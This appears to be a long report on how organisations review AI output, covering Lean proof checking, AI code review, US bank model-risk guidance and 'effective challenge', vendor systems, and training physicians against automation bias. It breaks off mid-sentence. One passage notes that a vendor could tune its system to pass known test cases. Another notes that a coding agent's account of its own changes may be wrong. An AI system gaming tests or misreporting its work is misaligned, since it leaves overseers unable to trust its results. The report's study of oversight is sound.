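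The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes checking proofs by computer as a way around a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result. This method already works with AI-written proofs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a tool from the company Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and writes a proof, and a separate checker verifies each step. Human mathematicians then write the explanation. In some cases the tool has solved an open research problem in about 24 hours.

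On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. People would have to read the arguments in the other 400 or so, or translate them into code.

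A proof checker would reject a proof in which a stray minus sign made one step fail, but it would accept a valid proof of a statement that itself had the wrong sign. It checks the proof only against the formal statement, so somebody has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper.

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* makes this point about an earlier set of ten AI-written proofs. A mistake in translating the claim may produce no error message, only "a theorem that is true and off target". Reviewers also need to look for shortcuts, such as a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished step. The ten main proofs contained no such placeholders.

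Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that two whole numbers, a and b, never differ by more than 10. She writes the claim in Lean as a − b ≤ 10, using the type for natural numbers. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean evaluates 3 − 50 as 0, and the statement holds whenever b is larger than a. The checker would accept a correct proof of this statement, but the proof would show only that a never exceeds b by more than 10. The original claim might still be false, because b could exceed a by more than 10.

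Confirming that a formal statement matches the original problem usually takes far less time than checking a long proof, but it can require just as much expertise. The reader has to understand the problem and every definition in the formal version, including any the AI wrote. Machine checking therefore helps more when reviewers are short of time than when they lack expertise.

Few organisations can use the method so directly. Security teams can do something similar with a working demonstration of an attack. A computer can run it to show that the flaw exists, though people still have to decide how much the flaw matters. The hospital can't define "a good staffing plan" precisely enough to prove that it has one, but software can check that no nurse works two shifts at once. This leaves an analyst more time for questions such as whether the ward has enough experienced staff.

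### Can AI help the reviewers?

Where no proof is possible, an organisation can have AI review AI output. This is already common in software. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combined a survey with interviews, only 1 per cent of developers had no experience of reviewing with AI. Among the rest, 79 per cent used it to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 per cent had it write comments that they then handled themselves, and 13 to 23 per cent let it comment on its own.

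AI review creates some extra work. When reviewing changes, 89 per cent of developers checked whether comments already posted by AI were valid. Only 25 per cent used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved most attention, and 13 per cent used it to choose between pull requests, although this kind of help seems best suited to reviewers who are short of time.

The survey does not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of volume. It also can't show that AI review made things worse or failed to help, because developers who had more trouble with volume may have turned to AI for that reason. Similarly, at the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84 per cent of changes by April 2026, yet careful human review was still slower than before the surge. The company handled more changes, but nobody compared the faults its AI reviewers missed with those that people would have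 caught.

The Swedish mammography trial provides stronger evidence that AI can reduce reviewers' workload. Radiologists using AI found more cancers in far fewer readings. AI saved them time mainly by sorting the examinations so that only the riskiest got a second reader. Software companies rarely have a follow-up like the trial's two-year one to show what their reviewers missed.

How much AI sorting helps depends on whether its errors differ from those in the work. Suppose 20 of the 200 weekly outputs are wrong, and the analysts find every error in the 120 they can check. If they pick outputs at random, they will find 12 errors on average. If an AI reviewer first flags 80 outputs, including 16 of the wrong ones, the analysts can check all 80 and find those 16. The other four errors are among the 120 unflagged outputs, so checking a random 40 of these will find 1.3 more on average, for a total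 of about 17.

But if the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the system that did the work, it may flag outputs no better than chance. The 80 flagged outputs would then contain eight errors and the random 40 would contain four, which makes 12 again. Flagging would do worse than chance if the most serious errors looked especially convincing to the AI. The random sample is worth keeping, even though it finds few errors when the AI reviewer is good, because it shows how many errors the reviewer misses.

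### Does organisational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast capabilities improve. Review is one example, because an organisation may need years to train reviewers, rewrite its procedures and learn which checks it can safely drop, while a better model can write more code immediately.

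The software studies give this view some support. The company with the doubling target took ten months to approach it. With AI, output per developer rose by 44 per cent in code projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Developers using AI did not clearly gain more than their colleagues after any of three major model releases. That last comparison is weak because few developers still worked without AI and a new model could have helped everyone at once.

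The opposing argument is that AI will eventually do the slow human work as well. In *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger theahura sees no reason to believe there is any human task AI cannot learn, "including manage other AIs". Companies can pay to record people doing the work and then train models on the recordings. If that succeeds with review, human reviewers will limit output only as long as organisations choose to use them. Competition may shorten that period, because a firm that waits for its reviewers could lose customers to one that doesn't. In mathematics, machines have already largely removed a human bottleneck for some work.

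This is a serious objection, and pointing to what current models do badly doesn't answer it. A better reply is that a recording of a reviewer at work shows what she approved but not whether she was right, and for a security design or a hospital plan that may take years to find out. AI can learn quickly where a computer can score the result at once, as in a proof, but judgements whose results arrive late should be harder for it to learn. Kapoor and colleagues' case is therefore stronger for work with slow or unclear feedback than for AI's effects in general.

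The disagreement is about how fast organisations will change, which is separate from how fast they can change safely. The company that He and colleagues studied merged the extra code with less human attention instead of waiting for its reviewers to catch up, and so far the share of changes it reverts has not risen. A shortage of reviewers slows an organisation down only if someone there can insist that unreviewed work waits.

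## What allows staff to challenge a system effectively?

Employees can rarely hold work back for review unless their organisation has given them that authority. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance on how banks should review the mathematical models they rely on, such as those that predict which borrowers will default. The guidance covered both what reviewers should test and how much influence they need.

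The guiding principle of US bank regulators' guidance on model risk is "effective challenge". The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)'s *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) defines this as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and produce appropriate changes. By this definition, a reviewer who finds a fault but can't get anyone to fix it has not challenged the model effectively. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017 with minor changes. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7.

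### What a model reviewer does

Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of its small-business loans will default within a year. The reviewer begins with the model's purpose and design. If the developers built the model from data on loans to long-established shops and the bank now lends to new restaurants, the prediction may be wrong even though every calculation is right. The regulators regarded misuse of a sound model as one of the two main sources of risk, along with errors in the model itself.

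She then changes the inputs to see how the predictions respond. If a 1 per cent fall in a borrower's revenue doubles the predicted risk, the model is probably unstable. She also tries extreme conditions, such as a deep recession, and compares the predictions with those of another model. Agreement between the models is only mildly reassuring, because both may depend on the same data.

In back-testing, she compares the model's predictions with what happened in a period that the developers did not use to build it. Suppose the bank made 5,000 loans, so the model predicted 100 defaults, but 130 borrowers defaulted. If each loan defaults independently of the others, the standard deviation is

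√(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 9.9

and the number of defaults should fall between about 81 and 119 in 95 per cent of years. On that basis, 130 defaults suggest that the model is too optimistic. But a bad year hurts many businesses at once, so loans don't default independently. If the underlying default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the range widens to about 47 to 153, and 130 is unremarkable. The reviewer needs to know something about lending to choose between these ranges. She would also want several years of results, and would check whether the extra defaults came from one type of borrower.

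*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, argues that some of the damage in the 2008 financial crisis occurred because banks' models underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, and too few independent people challenged the models.

Once the bank is using the model, the reviewer examines overrides, which are cases where staff ignored or changed its output. According to the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that the model needs rebuilding. The results can be hard to measure, though. When loan officers lend to applicants the model rejected, the bank can see whether the loans are repaid, but when officers turn away applicants the model approved, the bank can't find out whether those applicants would have repaid.

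### Expertise, independence and standing

Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depends on competence, incentives and influence. The regulators' 2026 replacement calls much the same conditions expertise, independence and organisational standing. Suppose the bank is about to rely on the loan model in a downturn, but the model's developers used data only from years of strong growth.

A reviewer without expertise confirms that the documents are complete and the calculations are correct, but approves the model without asking which years the data cover. A reviewer with expertise but no independence notices the problem, but her bonus depends on how much the bank lends, and she accepts the developers' assurance that the economy will soon recover. A reviewer with expertise and independence but no standing writes a clear report advising the bank not to use the model, and the head of lending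 launches it anyway.

In each case, the bank has a completed review on file. The regulators therefore suggested judging reviewers' influence partly by instances in which a review led the bank to change a model or how it used one.

The 2011 guidance says that a model's developers and users may be the best people to do some of the tests, but that somebody independent should examine their work. It also warns that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

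Challenging only unwelcome outputs can do damage even if every challenge is correct. Suppose half of a hospital's forecasts are six admissions a day too high and half are six too low, so they are right on average. The director of surgery questions the high ones, which would force her to cancel operations, and gets half of them corrected. She never questions the low ones. Each correction improves a forecast, but the forecasts are now 1.5 admissions a day too low on average (0.25 × 6 − 0.5 × 6), and the hospital will run short of beds more often than it expects.

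### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the principle of effective challenge but drops much of the detail about how to achieve it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | For banks the FDIC supervises, mainly those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion |
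| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex methods only, not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Reviewers' powers | Explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate findings | Enough standing and influence to bring about change |
| Reviewers' pay | Banks can tie it to the quality of reviews | Not mentioned |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
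| Overrides | Banks should track and analyse them | Not mentioned |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The 2011 text was officially guidance too, but American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, concluded that it was legally a rule.

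The change may weaken reviewers inside banks. A reviewer could previously tell the head of lending that examiners would object if the bank ignored her report. She can still say that the model is unsafe, but she can no longer rely on the guidance to support her. But annual reviews of minor models took time that reviewers could have spent on important ones. Banks can now concentrate on the models that could do the most harm, although they can also choose to do less reviewing overall.

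Organisational structure affects how rigorously staff review a model, because a reviewer whose manager wants the model approved has less reason to look for faults. The regulators now state that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. They are right that a separate department can do poor work, but structure still matters through its effect on rigour.

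### Generative and agentic AI fall outside the guidance

The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk-management practices. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning system that estimates the risk of default.

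Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the decision further in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*. She said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies might need a different approach. She expects other risk-management practices to support the use of generative and agentic AI in ways that encourage innovation.

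The exclusion changes little for some uses. Both versions of the guidance define a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, so a language model that drafts a memo about a borrower would not have counted in 2011 either. The old guidance asked only that banks keep rigorous control over less quantitative methods. The exclusion matters more when a language model produces numbers, for example by scoring loan applicants.

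There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because the usual tests fit language models poorly. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and a memo has no single outcome to check it against. The OCC's spring risk report, quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), listed lack of explainability among the problems with advanced AI and noted that banks' approaches to validating advanced AI are still evolving. The OCC also thought banks might expand their use of the technology for material financial decisions.

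American Banker's article accepts that the old framework did not fit generative AI, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. This objection is stronger for effective challenge than for the statistical tests, because back-testing may need a new form for a language model, while the model's reviewers still need expertise, independence and standing. Agents increase this need, because one agent's output can become another's input, and someone who reviews each agent separately may miss an error that spreads between them.

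In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the regulators would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk generally and on banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. DefenseStorm (2026), a security company that serves banks, reported that they had not issued it by mid-June. It does not appear to have come out since, so its questions are not yet known.

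By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that these policies could hinder oversight of growing AI risks, as Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

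### Central teams and local specialists

Under the 2011 guidance, reviewers need technical skill and a good knowledge of the business that uses the model. Few people have both, so an organisation has to decide whether to put its AI specialists in one central team or spread them among its departments.

A central team can employ people with deep technical skills, compare systems across departments and reject one without upsetting its own manager. But its members may know little about the work. At the hospital, they could back-test the admissions forecast thoroughly without learning that the emergency department across town was closing. An analyst in the operations team would know about the closure, but she reports to the manager who wants the forecast by Friday, and she may have no colleague who can check her tests.

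The 2011 guidance suggests a way to combine the two. The local analyst does the tests that depend on local knowledge, and an independent reviewer checks her work and adds tests. The hospital could also let the central team assess her performance as a reviewer, so that her pay doesn't depend on pleasing the operations manager. This would give her some independence without moving her away from the people who know about the closure.

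The guidance is based on the experience of supervisors and banks, not on experiments comparing ways of organising reviewers. Emanuel and colleagues' study of younger engineers, described earlier, gives some indirect support for keeping specialists together, but it measured how engineers developed, not whether anyone stopped a faulty system.

### Systems bought from vendors

Reviewers have less information when an organisation buys a system, because the vendor may keep its code and data secret. The 2011 guidance told banks to ask for evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the model, then to test it themselves by varying the inputs and comparing its predictions with their own results. It also told them to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case the vendor went out of business or the contract ended.

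The Federal Reserve's 2026 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still treats validation of vendor products as important and allows outsiders to do it. But it no longer mentions keeping knowledge in-house or planning for the loss of a vendor. It also omits the earlier expectation that somebody inside the bank should be able to understand and evaluate an outside reviewer's findings. Without such a person, a bank that buys both a model and its review can't judge the quality of either.

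Researchers compared the alerts from the sepsis model described earlier with what happened to patients, and discovered how poorly the model performed. A hospital with its own records and a capable analyst could make the same comparison without seeing the vendor's code.

Buyers also need test cases that the vendor has not seen, because a vendor could otherwise tune its system to pass them. Saved cases are particularly useful when the vendor updates the system. Suppose the old version gets 184 of 200 cases right and the new one gets 186. The new version may have fixed 11 cases and broken nine that the old one got right. If most of those nine involve elderly patients, a hospital that saw only the small improvement in the total would miss a serious problem.

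American regulators may soon expect less paperwork from banks that rely on vendors. In September they proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on vendor relationships, and the comment period now runs until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that banks could decide that other factors make up for information a vendor can't share. Banks would no longer need a full inventory of their vendors, though they would remain liable for what vendors do on their behalf. Like the new model guidance, the proposal would not be binding.

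Banks could also join a consortium to manage vendor risks together. This could give small banks access to experts whom none of them could afford alone, although a fault that the shared reviewers missed might then affect every member. Banks can also lack bargaining power with vendors. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports regulators' statement that the companies running banks' core systems sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt their checks. A skilled reviewer can't examine records that the vendor refuses to provide, so the bank needs to negotiate access before it signs the contract.

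A hospital can't assign a reviewer to an AI system it doesn't know it has, and some health organisations may not know which systems they have bought. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that many have incomplete or outdated lists of vendors, and that vendors leave some AI risks unreported. The guide is management advice, so it is weaker evidence of how common the problem is than an audit of hospitals' records would be.

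### Time to review and safety in objecting

An organisation has to decide what happens if a review is unfinished on the planned launch date. Developers have a strong reason to give reviewers the data they need early if the launch must wait for the review, but little reason if it can go ahead anyway. The 2011 guidance gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use and to make temporary exceptions, subject to controls such as deadlines for finishing the review. The 2026 guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validation when the need is urgent, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime.

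Delaying a fraud detector lets some fraud through, so a sensible compromise is to launch the system for a small share of cases while the review continues. But the organisation should decide in advance who can approve this and when the permission ends, or the temporary exception may become permanent.

A reviewer who objects also takes a personal risk. Her colleagues will remember that she delayed the launch of a sound system, but if she keeps quiet about a flawed one, she may have changed jobs by the time it fails years later. To counter this, the 2011 guidance encourages banks to reward critical, unbiased reviews and to build a culture in which people question decisions, but it contains no specific rule against punishing reviewers who object.

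Paying reviewers for each objection would create a different problem, because they would gain by rejecting sound systems. Rewarding well-reasoned reviews, including those that approve a system, would be better. Even then, reviewers may find it hard to object if senior managers have publicly committed to using more AI, as they had at the company where one of the recruiters described earlier worked.

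### Auditing the ability to challenge

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's internal auditors were to assess the objectivity, competence and standing of its main reviewers. Auditors who had helped validate models were not to take part in assessing the overall system. The 2026 guidance is less specific. Where internal audit is involved, its role is generally to judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective.

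Audits of paperwork can easily miss a lack of skill. American Banker's article says many banks have an AI committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using others, but argues that these can create an appearance of control without the substance. It cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which only 21 per cent of companies had a mature way of governing AI agents, while nearly three-quarters planned to deploy them within two years. Deloitte sells governance advice, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Even a company with mature governance might have no one able to find a fault in an agent's work.

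An auditor could test that ability directly by extending the planted-error tests described earlier to whole systems and following each fault until someone fixes it. If nobody finds a fault, the reviewers may lack expertise, time or data. If a reviewer notices a fault but leaves it out of her report, she may be afraid to object or have a stake in the launch. If she reports it and managers launch the system anyway, the reviewers know enough but lack the authority to act, so more training won't help.

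## Which training and working practices preserve skill and judgement?

Training is the obvious remedy when reviewers have the authority to object but lack the skill. A general course on how AI works and where it goes wrong is cheap and can cover everyone at once, but even this is rare in medicine. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5 per cent used AI tools and 97.1 per cent reported no formal instruction in AI.

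### Physicians who had taken a course in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave half of the physicians error-free recommendations and planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases.

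Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the harm of a wrong recommendation. If the scores cover all six cases and the planted errors affected only the three that contained them, physicians lost about 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of each group consulted the model, so some physicians may never have seen the errors. But a good model would not be seriously wrong in half of its cases, so the trial doesn't show how often AI would mislead physicians in practice.

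Sánchez points out that the trial can't show whether the course failed, because every participant had taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points overall to the same errors, the course halved the damage, but if they would have lost 14, it made no difference. The trial does show that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared an untrained control group with people who learned about AI by playing the part of a language model being trained. The trained group scored 55.2 on a measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for the control group, but did not score clearly higher on the items about recognising persuasion or influence by AI. Knowing more about AI in general may not help someone notice that a particular answer is wrong.

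General training might still help people benefit from good AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when combined with AI-literacy training. Better decisions with AI assistance would not show that physicians keep their unassisted skill.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

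A hospital analyst who writes down her own forecast of 55 admissions before she sees the AI's forecast of 62 has a difference to explain. She also gets some practice at forecasting, and the hospital can later check her recorded forecast against actual admissions.

The trial by Everett and colleagues, described earlier, tested this order of work. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about three points higher overall than those who answered first. This difference could be due to chance, because the trial was designed to detect a gap of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 per cent better (interval 1.1 to 16).

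People who have already given an answer may be reluctant to change it. This reluctance leads to more mistakes when the AI is usually right, as it was in this trial, but it could protect people when the AI is wrong. Whether people do better answering before or after they see the AI's answer may therefore depend on how reliable the AI is.

Giving their own answer before seeing the AI's took clinicians about a minute longer per case, on top of ten and a half minutes, though this difference could also be chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six clinicians, all in the answer-first group, who had not followed the instructions. Some of them had pasted in the case without their own answer. An employer that wants staff to judge first should probably have the software withhold the AI's answer until they have entered their own.

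Asking for a confidence rating makes the record more useful. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people adopted the AI's 81.8 per cent of the time if their confidence was lowest and 35.9 per cent if it was highest. The analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people. Deferring to the AI when unsure is sensible if confidence matches accuracy, but an analyst who is confidently wrong will reject good advice. The hospital can identify such analysts only by scoring their first answers.

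People who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer have therefore made better decisions than people without AI, but not better than people who saw the AI's answer first. It is unknown whether judging first preserves people's skill at working without AI. The closest evidence is the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more. However, participants chose when to ask, so working alone for longer may not have caused the improvement.

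### Scheduled work without AI

In their letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande and colleagues recommend "deliberate AI-off practice", meaning periods of routine work or simulation with the system turned off. Aviation regulators have published similar advice about manual flying.

*Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, says that an airline's policy should identify suitable opportunities for manual flying on ordinary flights. It also makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft manually. The FAA still lists this guidance as active, but it is not law. US regulations do require airlines to train pilots in manual flying, but airlines can meet those requirements without following the guidance.

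The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. Airlines should consider factors such as workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience when choosing these opportunities. EASA also wants them to monitor flight data for deviations, to weigh the benefits of practice against its drawbacks. The advice is voluntary and doesn't specify how often pilots should practise.

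European airlines' policies on cockpit automation vary widely. Some require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing the unassisted skills of pilots who have worked for years under these policies. Until someone does, the aviation rules are better evidence of what experts consider prudent than of how much practice people need.

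In the colonoscopy studies, both the Polish and the Japanese doctors kept doing some procedures without AI, but only the Polish doctors' unassisted detection fell. If AI caused that fall, regular work without it is not always enough to prevent a decline. Neither study assigned doctors to different amounts of unassisted practice, so we can't tell from them whether more of it would have helped.

What people practise also matters. Casner and colleagues found that the airline pilots they tested had more trouble with navigation than with the controls. The hospital's analysts should therefore practise choosing the data and the method. Retyping last year's spreadsheet would not exercise the skill most likely to fade.

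Suppose a forecast takes an analyst one hour with AI and four hours by hand. If she does one in ten by hand, her average time per forecast rises by 30 per cent, to 1.3 hours. In medicine, practising without AI may also mean that some patients miss out on a useful tool. Budzyń and colleagues reply that although randomised trials have found that AI improves detection, many observational studies have not. Simulation lets clinicians practise without withholding the tool from patients, provided the simulated cases are realistic.

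### When should trainees get access?

Singh and colleagues list several ways institutions keep trainees involved in the work. Some reserve certain settings for work without AI, some require trainees to handle a minimum number of cases before they can use AI, and some extend access in stages. Shell, the energy company, requires early-career staff to frame a problem before using AI. These rules all aim to prevent never-skilling, in which trainees who rely on AI fail to develop a skill in the first place.

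The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) has published a curriculum for doctors who use AI, but it gives no recommendation on when trainees should start. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues explain in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that the evidence was too limited for one. Specialists voted anonymously on the curriculum's six statements in February 2025.

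| ESGE statement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Doctors using AI need basic competence in standard procedures | 93% |
| They need a basic understanding of AI to evaluate and use it | 90% |
| Educational programmes should combine AI literacy with practice on approved systems | 99% |
| Doctors should know about biases such as over-accepting AI's advice or dismissing it | 93% |
| They should learn not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions | 97% |
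| Performance indicators need monitoring before, during and after AI's introduction | 92% |

The first statement implies a rough order, in which doctors learn basic skills before they use AI. Mori and colleagues say that no evidence directly supports this, and they infer it from studies in which AI helped doctors who already had those skills. They could not formally grade the quality of the evidence for any of the statements because prospective studies were lacking, so the percentages measure only how far specialists agreed.

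The sixth statement is the most useful for preserving skill. A hospital that recorded unassisted detection rates before introducing AI would notice a fall like the one in Poland. Mori and colleagues say hospitals might then consider withdrawing the AI. They also suggest hospitals may need a "washout" period without AI to fairly assess its effect on doctors' abilities.

Others argue against making trainees wait to use AI. Lei, Marlicz and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding artificial intelligence literacy in endoscopy training*, cite a recent cohort study in which doctors who had trained with AI detection performed better in the long term than those who had trained conventionally. They suggest that early exposure may reinforce careful inspection. However, the doctors were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Lei and colleagues also warn that using AI too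 early risks dependency.

Tsim and colleagues would set access to AI by task instead of by year of training. A trainee might use AI to search the literature while working out the diagnosis herself, then use it for diagnosis once she could diagnose alone. This seems better than a single start date, because people learn different parts of a job at different speeds. But the framework is untested, and it relies on trainees judging their own abilities well. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95 to 98 per cent overestimated their performance with simulated patients, so a supervisor would probably have to decide when a trainee is ready for each task.

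Staged access, in which trainees work without AI before they start using it, has not yet been shown to improve either their later performance without AI or their decisions with it. Trainees also produce less while they learn without AI. A hospital department that takes on several trainees each year could test staged access cheaply by randomly assigning some of them to start using AI six months later than the rest, then assessing everyone without AI at the end of the second year.

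### Asking people to think before they accept

When tools show the AI's reasoning so that people will check it, people can end up relying more on wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found this effect when the AI gave its reasoning in writing. Highlighting the relevant passages had no detectable effect.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar result among people labelling material with an AI model's help. When the model was wrong, three formats that showed its judgement made raters significantly less accurate than raters without help, cutting the odds of a correct label by 30 to 54 per cent. The two most harmful formats combined the judgement with evidence and reasoning. Accuracy was also slightly lower when raters saw the judgement alone or a format that left it out, but these differences were not significant.

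A display can also change how often people accept advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75 per cent of the time. People followed its correct advice in 67.8 per cent of cases with one display and 77.4 per cent with another. But people using the second display also rejected less of the wrong advice (35.4 per cent, against 43.8 per cent with the first).

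Across all the displays, people rejected about 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the correct advice. The ratio of these rates, d/f in the review model described earlier, is about 1.4, whereas an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time needs a reviewer with a ratio above 3. If rejecting correct advice always led to a wrong answer, people would have done better to accept everything. A practice that makes people more suspicious therefore helps only if most of the extra advice they reject is wrong.

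Other tools make the person do the reasoning. *Agents That Teach* (Mehra, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes programming tools that require learners to engage with a problem before they see the AI's code, or to explain the code in their own words before accepting it. Such barriers may be necessary because, according to research that Singh and colleagues cite, learners ask for too much help even when they understand the long-term drawbacks. The guided mathematics tutor in Turkey took a similar approach, and it avoided harm but did not raise exam scores.

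Mehra and colleagues worry that questions at every step would interrupt experienced developers, who would learn to ignore them. Their system, SHIELD, lets the coding agent finish and asks questions afterwards. Suppose an agent changes how a payment program retries a failed connection, so that it waits longer after each failure. SHIELD collects the agent's account of what it changed, which alternatives it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD then checks whether the developer has already shown that she understands the idea. If not, it queues a question for her to answer when she likes. If her answer reveals a gap, it offers a short lesson, then tests her again.

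SHIELD is a prototype that Mehra and colleagues at Accenture have not yet tested in a user study. They report only promising feedback from coworkers, so there is no evidence that it improves either assisted or unassisted work. A developer with a deadline can also skip the questions. The lessons depend on the agent's account of its own choices, so if the agent misunderstood the problem, the developer might learn its mistake.

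### Showing people where the AI goes wrong

People can focus their scrutiny better if they know which answers are doubtful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had again planted serious errors, this time in the recommendations for three cases. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's benchmark score, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

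Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some of the best evidence for any practice in this area, because the trial was randomised and compared physicians with the same kind of training. But it shows only that assisted decisions improved. A physician who rejects advice because it is rated red may be no better at seeing what is wrong with the advice, and may do worse if the ratings fail. The rating will also mislead her if the other models share the first one's mistake. The trial tested the benchmark score and the case ratings together, so it can't show which helped.

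Feedback on the AI's actual errors could teach people to recognise doubtful answers without a traffic light. Each week the hospital could show its analysts the AI's forecast, their own and the number of patients who arrived. After a few months they might notice that the AI does badly after public holidays. The experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined provide some correlational evidence that feedback improves assisted decisions. Whether it also improves later unassisted work is an open question.

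Feedback should cover the AI's successes as well as its failures. Mori and colleagues warn of "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a system make a mistake dismiss its later advice even when that advice is right. An analyst who hears only about the three worst forecasts of the year may stop using a system that forecasts better than she does in most weeks. The main difficulty is finding out the right answers, which is easy for weekly admissions but slow or impossible for many business decisions.

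Simulation can supply feedback where real outcomes arrive too late. Lei and colleagues suggest training doctors on simulated cases in which the AI disagrees with them, which would show whether they trust it too much or too little. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. However, according to Mori and colleagues, no study in endoscopy or elsewhere has tested training aimed specifically at how people interact with AI.

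### Planted-error audits

The planted-error tests described earlier can help an organisation check whether any of these practices is working. Suppose the hospital adds 50 faulty forecasts to its analysts' normal work over several months, and they catch 30. The estimated detection rate is 60 per cent. Its standard error is

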